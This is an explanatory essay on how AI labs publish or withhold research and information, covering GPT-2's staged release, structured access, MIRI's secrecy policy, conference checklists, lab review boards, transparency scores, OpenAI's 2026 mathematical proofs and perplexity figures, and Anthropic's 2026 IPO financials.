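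Commercial secrecy also raises doubts about motives that Breit did not face. The physicists he dealt with wanted to publish, so withholding a paper went against their interests and nobody had reason to suspect their motives. An AI company may gain from withholding its methods, and the Partnership on AI warns that it could pass this off as responsible publication. The NSA's experience suggests that researchers will not trust a reviewer who benefits from secrecy, so a company that asks others to accept its judgement would need to show its reasons to someone with nothing to gain from secrecy.

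## Attempts to limit AI publication on safety grounds

In 2018 AI researchers argued mostly about how to make their field more open. Many protested against a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because only subscribers could read it (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*). That February, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. They asked whether some research, such as work on computer security or on ways to fool AI systems, should go through a risk assessment before publication.

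*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, left open whether AI researchers should assess the risk of misuse before publishing their work. Biologists and computer security researchers already made such assessments, but it might have been too early for AI, which few critical systems relied on. The report also suggested that laboratories could share some findings only with organisations that met security and ethical standards, or could sell access to a model as an online service without revealing how it worked. It said limits on code were unlikely to stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it. It also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse to protect a company's competitive position, and so called for anyone who restricted publication to give their reasons in public.

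The report was not binding, but OpenAI, then a nonprofit, took a similar view in its charter, which said that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the misuse report, also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 a year later.

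### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 and released a small version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and key parts of the data. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, about 13 times as many as the small one. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. The model continued any text that a user began. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article.

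| Date in 2019 | Weights (millions) | Who could get the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 | Anyone |
| May | 345 | Anyone |
| From May | 762 and 1,500 | Selected partners working on defences against misuse |
| August | 762 | Anyone |
| November | 1,500 | Anyone |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse while its partners studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on whether they found GPT-2's text credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model to imitate extremist propaganda.

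*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some commentators reacted by accusing OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others said it had betrayed its mission and should call itself "ClosedAI". The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI did get publicity, but that doesn't establish its motive. It had also done what Brundage and colleagues asked by describing what the model could do, what it was withholding and why, which gave critics specific claims to attack.

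Several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. Grover's developers held back their largest model partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs released a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, reasoning that versions of Grover and GPT-2 of that size were already public. If every developer reasons this way, each release of a larger model raises the size that others consider acceptable to publish.

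Others could also rebuild GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, made his own copy of the full model and planned to publish it, but decided not to, to help establish a norm of responsible release. Two Brown University graduates, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, put another copy online in August 2019, so Leahy's restraint did little to keep such a model out of circulation. A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which set out to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's next model.

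When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it reported that people found its text only slightly more convincing than that of the previous version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such models themselves.

The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since anyone could download a version half the size, or the copy from Brown, for more than two months before the full release. But neither is certain, because good machine-written propaganda is hard to recognise.

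### Structured access

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages. In June 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights, only through an online service. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this arrangement, now called structured access, and most leading companies use it for their best models.

Under structured access, a customer's program sends text to the company's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The company can check requests for misuse, limit how many each customer makes and block certain uses. It can still release the model gradually, by admitting a few trusted users before opening the service to everyone, but it can reverse each step, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

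Structured access does not necessarily protect the knowledge behind a model. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, and Wasil and colleagues cite research suggesting that the release sped up the spread of similar models by attracting publicity, revealing methods and encouraging open-source tools. Brundage and colleagues had also wondered how such a service could remain effective as more people became able to build their own AI. Open-weight models are now only months behind the leading models, so someone denied access by one company can download a slightly weaker model.

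The arrangement also lets companies charge for each request, so they may be tempted to exaggerate the dangers of release. To counter this "pretext problem", Crootof suggests that laboratories explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can weigh the commercial value of secrecy against the credibility of the danger.

### A research institute that kept its results private

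Three months before the GPT-2 announcement, MIRI adopted a much broader policy. The institute worked mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication was likely to make AI safer.

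Soares feared that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower limits for the result of a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so he thought similar insights into AI would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers discover how to build programs that recognise images. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's work would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, so he favoured caution and potentially very long delays before publication.

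Soares also thought privacy would help his researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas because they did not yet know whether the ideas were dangerous. At retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, they reported thinking more freely. The institute would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to people who had little use for them. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems. Axios quoted Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences.

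MIRI's private research has produced very little. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had found most exciting had "largely failed". The project sought new foundations for AI that did not rely on current machine learning. Most of the institute's other research remained private by default, though it published some theoretical work. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute later made public communication and policy its top priority, after growing more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time.

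Soares did not know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, so the failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders cannot investigate the question or judge whether the results would have been dangerous. Secrecy may also have reduced donations to MIRI. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader called withholding most of MIRI's work a poor strategy for raising money from the public. An employee replied that safety was not why the institute published no complete list of its output. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

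### What researchers thought of prepublication review

A norm for the whole field needs support from people who never chose to work under a policy like MIRI's. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, such as a program that makes realistic video or finds flaws in software. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*

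The discussions suggested that one company's refusal to publish might only delay a finding by months or years, so the company would need a plan for using that time. Many guests thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to suppress its results. In an informal survey of 20 researchers afterwards, one group favoured openness in almost all cases, another review before publication, and a third sharing within trusted groups. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same standards.

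Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed a much larger group for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, they wrote to 3,030 researchers whose papers had appeared at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

The researchers asked whether institutions that do machine learning research, including companies, governments and universities, should practise prepublication review, defined as a strong norm or policy of holding serious and informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

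Among respondents, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Answers from companies and universities did not differ significantly. A norm of withholding model weights would therefore probably have met less resistance than a norm of withholding papers.

The 59% may overstate support for real restrictions, because an author can agree to a discussion without accepting that a panel may forbid publication. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did were more likely to work in universities. The answers are also seven years old and predate ChatGPT.

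### Conference rules

The NeurIPS conference had power over authors because they wanted to publish there. In 2020 it required them for the first time to include a statement on their work's possible effects on society. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, it also rejected four on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them.

In Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the organisation made six recommendations to spread such habits:

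- Researchers should report their work's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
- They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- Heads of laboratories should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
- They should praise researchers who identify harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should consider possible consequences during peer review.
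- They should also set up a separate review process based on a paper's risk.

The Partnership on AI could not enforce any of this, and its meetings had revealed wide disagreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS replaced its impact statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. In later versions, authors who release a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse also state whether they have provided safeguards. The conference rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question and explain why.

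Because authors can complete a checklist quickly, they can easily treat it as a formality. Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that conference checklists sped up the sharing of code and data, so there is little reason to expect checklists to make researchers much more cautious. Sharing and caution can also conflict. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that withholds its training data for safety and has its paper rejected because the conference requires public data. Conference review also often comes too late to prevent a leak of dangerous information, because many authors post their papers online before review ends.

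### Review boards inside laboratories

A laboratory can review its researchers' work before publishing it. In a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said that it generally shares its research but first reviews the risk of abuse. Google considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the danger. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations.

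In 2023 Wasil and colleagues proposed that leading laboratories set up "catastrophic risk review boards", inspired partly by the American board that reviewed the H5N1 papers. Each board would have at least one member from the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Before a major publication or model release, researchers would answer questions about possible misuse, effects on competition between laboratories and alternatives to full disclosure. Board members would read the abstract, skim the paper and quickly approve harmless work. For other work, they could recommend full, partial or no publication.

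Wasil and colleagues expected only about three to ten major decisions to need full review at the rate laboratories were then publishing. They suggested a time limit, such as two weeks, to prevent long delays. The boards would still take time from safety research, and a member who opposed a paper that executives wanted to publish might fear retaliation. Researchers might also fill in the questionnaire only to justify a decision they had already made.

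Each laboratory would decide whether its board's advice was binding, and the board would consider the company's interests as well as the danger. The reviewers would have a stake in the outcome, a conflict like the one cryptographers saw at the NSA. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could run the boards later. Outsiders would be more credible, but companies would have to let them read unpublished methods.

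Wasil and colleagues recommend private, dated archives, where a withheld paper could stay until another team published something similar. The physicist Robert Hooke similarly protected his claim to the law of springs by first publishing it as an anagram. But the two teams would probably still have to share the credit, and someone would have to judge whether their findings were similar enough. Useful safety research could also remain hidden, so Wasil and colleagues would let researchers appeal for an exemption.

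### Which practices lasted

| Practice | Who enforced it | Main cost to those who followed it | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Nobody outside the laboratory | Delay and public criticism | Build and publish a copy |
| Structured access | The company running the service | Safeguards and monitoring, offset by customers' payments | Release a model with open weights |
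| MIRI's private research | MIRI | Less collaboration and outside scrutiny | Publish similar ideas |
| NeurIPS checklist | The conference | Some extra paperwork | Publish elsewhere |
| Review inside a laboratory | Its managers | Staff time and delay | Publish first |

Some of these practices lasted even though rivals could ignore all of them. The NeurIPS checklist survived because the conference could reject papers whose authors ignored it, and because complying took little effort, which also limits what the checklist can achieve. Companies kept structured access because they could profit from it even if competitors released open weights.

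OpenAI endured months of criticism for its staged release of GPT-2 and then gave the model away. Connor Leahy, who had replicated it, gave up the credit for publishing his copy, and others published one anyway. A gradual release makes more commercial sense when the company keeps the weights and can charge each new group of users.

Laboratories still review some models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and outsiders can examine the tests and reasons the laboratories publish. Reviews of papers are much harder to examine, because if a laboratory never publishes a finding, outsiders may not know it exists, let alone whether the reviewers feared misuse or wanted to protect a product.

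## What the leading companies publish and withhold

OpenAI and Google publish less about their AI models than they once did. Company statements and staff accounts suggest some of the reasons.

### OpenAI and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI moved away from its 2015 promise of openness slowly at first. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that it would publish less, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, it still gave the model's size, its structure and the sources of its training data.

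With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing most details of how it built its models. Its technical report of March 2023 covered test results and risks but left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended the change in an interview with The Verge. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that he said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for open release to make sense. But he told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing.

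Companies rarely rank their motives in public like this, and the missing details fit his ranking. The number of chips OpenAI used would immediately help a rival plan its own model but is almost useless to a fraudster. Fox Business mentions the risk of copyright claims as another possible motive.

### Google's rule of products first

Google published the transformer design in 2017 and several hundred AI studies between 2019 and early 2023. Then ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built on that design, surprised Google. According to Fox Business, which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources, Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, partly because it was concerned that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

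This rule delays papers because they are commercially valuable, whether or not they are dangerous, so even a harmless way to make a chatbot cheaper would have to wait. Google also reviewed research for possible abuse, as it had said in 2019.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported further restrictions on publishing at Google DeepMind. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a tougher approval process. They said the laboratory was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to wider research.

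Both newspaper accounts of Google's policy rely on unnamed sources, so the details are less certain than OpenAI's published reasons. If the accounts are right, outsiders should be careful with the papers Google does publish, because leaving out unflattering comparisons makes a company's models look better than they are.

### Company researchers at conferences

If companies generally became more secretive, their researchers should write a smaller share of published papers. At the five AI conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, the share of experimental papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024.

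A smaller share does not necessarily mean that companies published fewer papers. The conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so the share could have fallen because universities published many more. The count also combines frontier laboratories with banks and small software firms, and it ends before the restrictions that the Financial Times reported.

The papers that companies still publish have become better documented. Until 2017, purely academic papers usually gave more of the details needed to repeat an experiment, but from 2018, papers with industry authors did. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that resembles academic research, whose code and data no longer give them a commercial advantage. This would explain how conference papers could become more open while the most valuable research disappeared from conferences, but the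 study did not test this idea.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their leading models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). For example, a company can earn points for disclosing how much computing power it used, its five largest sources of licensed data, or how often it enforces its rules against misuse.

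The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, also did well. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

The figure fell from 58 to 40, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators, the companies and how they collected information.

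| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Companies' own reports | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Some of the new indicators are demanding. To meet one of them, a company must measure and disclose how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to show its model's abilities. No company did this adequately, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as it had in 2024 could still have lost a point.

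The scores also depend on how the information is collected. In 2024 the researchers asked every company for a report, and the companies used those reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Mistral did not provide a report in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. But Meta and OpenAI provided reports, and their scores still fell by 29 and 14 points.

Some companies certainly became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Rankings also suggest a real change, since they depend less than scores do on how hard the indicators are. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

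A company can release its models' weights and still disclose little else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both released the weights of the models under review, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models have had far more influence, averaged 30.

Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how those models affect the economy. Fear of misuse cannot explain much of this secrecy. Knowing what data labellers earn or how much water a datacentre used would not help anyone attack a hospital. Rivals might learn a little from such facts, but embarrassment, legal risk and the effort of collecting the information seem at least as likely to keep them private. Companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher on transparency.

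The index weights every indicator equally, so a company can score high without disclosing what matters most for safety. Companies also get credit for publishing test results even if outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Repeatability is a separate indicator, and companies often failed it.

### Mathematical proofs by an unreleased model

In 2026 OpenAI also had to decide how to publish discoveries its models had made in other fields. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and outside mathematicians soon wrote papers that built on the results. Some of them found that the work was less original than it first seemed. Scientific American reported that the main step of one result combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI had apparently overlooked in its announcement.

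On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It said that an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, had found the proof. The announcement led to a dispute over credit, because outside mathematicians had unpublished research on the same problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raised the question of whether scientists can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work.

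In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, divided into 372 groups of results. The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. OpenAI had been consulting a separate advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. That group had warned that companies could get ahead of the rest of mathematics if they alone had the strongest models, and had asked companies not to try advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still refused to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*.

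OpenAI did change its method. On 26 October it announced three more results and said that experts it called "shepherds" would help to decide how to release each one, as described by Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. The plans differed:

- For a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, OpenAI released the model's work and left mathematicians to organise the checking.
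- For a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some computer problems must be, it released the work and planned to set up an outside group to interpret it.
- For a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense, it gave the material to five physicists and published nothing but a description.

The Verge interviewed researchers about these plans. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, reports that the researchers took the results seriously but were tired of how OpenAI handled them. Many wanted the whole field to help check the results, and asked why OpenAI should pick the experts who controlled the process.

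### The dispute over the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's model had written the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September. The company said it delayed release because the work was so long and complex, and waited for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That version was ready on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University. The advisory group therefore saw "no scientific reason" for further delay. In its statement, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, the group said understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone.

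The five physicists wanted to check the proof before publishing it. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published the Lean version, about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they still withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. They released everything they had on 25 November.

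*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains both the delay and the physicists' change of mind. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to confirm that it proves the intended claim. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills, so the physicists had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier research. They still favoured a short, fixed delay, but concluded that physicists should agree on the policy in an open discussion instead of leaving it to the group that applies it.

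Woit was not persuaded, and argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy had protected misleading claims for a month. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' main theory of particles. Once Woit could read the material, he objected that it contained no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that explains why many particles have mass.

The physicists' checks were useful, but outsiders can do similar work on a published proof. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge took four weeks to show that the Lean code and the written paper did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thought the code probably contained a correct solution. The Yang–Mills committee withheld its material for about four weeks after the announcement.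 It could have published the proof on the first day with a warning that nobody had checked it, as it eventually did with the rest.

OpenAI created much of the problem by announcing the proof before anyone outside could read it. The scientists Merton described had to publish to win recognition, but a famous company can get weeks of press coverage just by saying what it has done.

Neither OpenAI nor the committee gave misuse as the reason for the delay. A proof is easier to share than most of what a laboratory makes, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model that wrote it. But the proofs do not show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much computing power each success took, so they are a poor guide to its general ability.

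### What OpenAI's perplexity figures mean

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of progress that it had previously kept private. A language model learns in pre-training by predicting the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it did not see in training, and a lower figure is better.

For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Suppose it gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. The geometric mean of these is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so here it is 4, and the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens, the general formula is

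log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. Researchers usually report this logarithm, which they also call cross-entropy loss.

The table converts the published figures, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual. One figure comes from Microsoft, which tested its own model on the same data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
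|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model when its mathematical breakthroughs began | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models that OpenAI expects to have major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The improvements look small, but OpenAI says surprising new abilities have appeared along the way. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values.

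Outsiders can learn most from how the figure changes over time. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come mostly from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pre-training improved quickly again. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing some of the work.

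Outsiders cannot check any of this, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model can have a worse score per token without being a worse predictor. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.8 with four-byte tokens is equivalent to 1.0 with five-byte tokens, since both are 0.2 per byte. Microsoft's figure is directly comparable only because the company had the same test data and uses the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories report results per byte.

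The figures also do not show how much room for improvement remains. No model can reach zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining gap if that value were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage. The figures reveal capability but not method, so in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of the figures on safety would depend on how close the race is. Microsoft can now see that its model is close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals can also learn from the post that a value of 0.76 is achievable and that mathematical breakthroughs came with it, though they cannot aim at that number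 precisely without the test data.

### Common limits on development

OpenAI published the figures partly to support its proposal that frontier developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would stop there until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki fears that AI could produce a rush of improvements in pre-training as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics, and that safety research would not keep up.

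Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who writes as Tenobrus and prefers limits based on perplexity to limits on computing power, because laboratories are learning to get more from the same computing power. A limit on perplexity, unlike one on chips, would account for that progress.

But OpenAI's figures are the best evidence that a limit on perplexity alone is not enough. If the company had promised in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, it could still have made most of the progress that led to GPT-5.2. Reasoning before answering makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. A limit would therefore need to include tests of what the finished system can do.

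Someone would also have to measure every company's models on the same text and keep that text secret, because a company that trained on it could change its score. So publishing each company's figures would help the public only if a trusted outsider, such as an embedded evaluator, had run the test.

Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. Nathan Calvin argued that the figures could not be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. That may not be true of every company, since one that had fallen behind would have more to lose by revealing it. Anthropic may also have a legal reason to wait, because it had recently sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz thinks American securities law could make releasing such a figure risky before a restricted period ends on 14 December.

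## Financial records

A laboratory's accounts show who pays for its research, and so who might influence it, and how much of the money goes to computing. They also help outsiders judge how much pressure a laboratory is under to release its next model, because a company with large bills can less easily delay a release for months of extra testing. Few laboratories published full accounts before 2026, so the public relied mostly on leaks and the figures companies chose to announce.

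### What the law requires

In the United States, most charities have to file a yearly tax return and show it to anyone who asks. The return lists income, the main kinds of spending and the pay of the best-paid staff, though a charity can usually remove donors' names from the public copy. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its early finances are unusually well documented. Its returns show that it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, roughly a quarter of its expenses. In the return for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it had dropped that sentence by the return for 2018. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, and after that the charity's returns no longer covered most of OpenAI's spending.

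A private American company generally does not have to publish its accounts. It gives figures to tax officials, lenders and investors, who normally keep them confidential. British law requires most private companies to file accounts that anyone can read, and DeepMind's showed that it spent around $440 million in 2017. In the United States, a private company still appears in other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, when Anthropic had not yet published any accounts.

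A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with its accounts, main risks and ownership. Once listed, it must report every quarter and announce important events in between. These rules protect investors, so they require safety disclosures only where a failure could cost investors money. Separate laws cover safety reporting.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October, almost five months later. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic had priced them at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble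 for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The table gives the main results in billions of dollars. The figures for 2025 come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), those for the first half of 2026 from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and those for the nine months to September from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The third quarter's computing costs and net loss are the nine-month figures minus the first-half figures.

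| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | More than 8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | About 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

The operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 1.6 times its revenue on computing alone. Computing costs fell to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and in the second quarter the company made its first operating profit, of $974 million, before returning to a loss in the third. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the main cause was $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead. Another $2 billion was non-cash charges for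 a donation-matching programme.

### Why the net loss was so large

Most of the net loss of $80.7 billion involved no spending. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $100 million in return for a note that can be exchanged for a million shares, when each share is worth $100. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $300 million. Under accounting rules, the company records the $200 million increase in what it owes as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

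Anthropic's charge for notes that convert into shares, and for similar instruments, came to $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, describe it as a one-time charge, but Hindustan Times lists smaller ones in each of the three previous years, including $34.3 billion in 2025. The charge grew because the company became more valuable. It is still a cost to the other shareholders, because the lenders get their shares for less than the current price.

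The cash figures are a better measure of how much the business had consumed. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. He wrote before the third-quarter loss, and his view depends on revenue keeping up with the bills Anthropic has agreed to pay.

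### Run rate and revenue

AI companies often announce their "run rate", an estimate of what they would earn in a year if their latest sales continued. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, yet its revenue for that year was just under $4.6 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) gives the company's definition:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

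A run rate of $9 billion means Anthropic was earning about $750 million a month in December. The filings show that it had earned much less per month earlier in the year.

| Part of 2025 | Revenue (billions of dollars) | The same pace over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| July to September | 1.38 | 5.5 |
| October to December | About 2.05 | About 8.2 |
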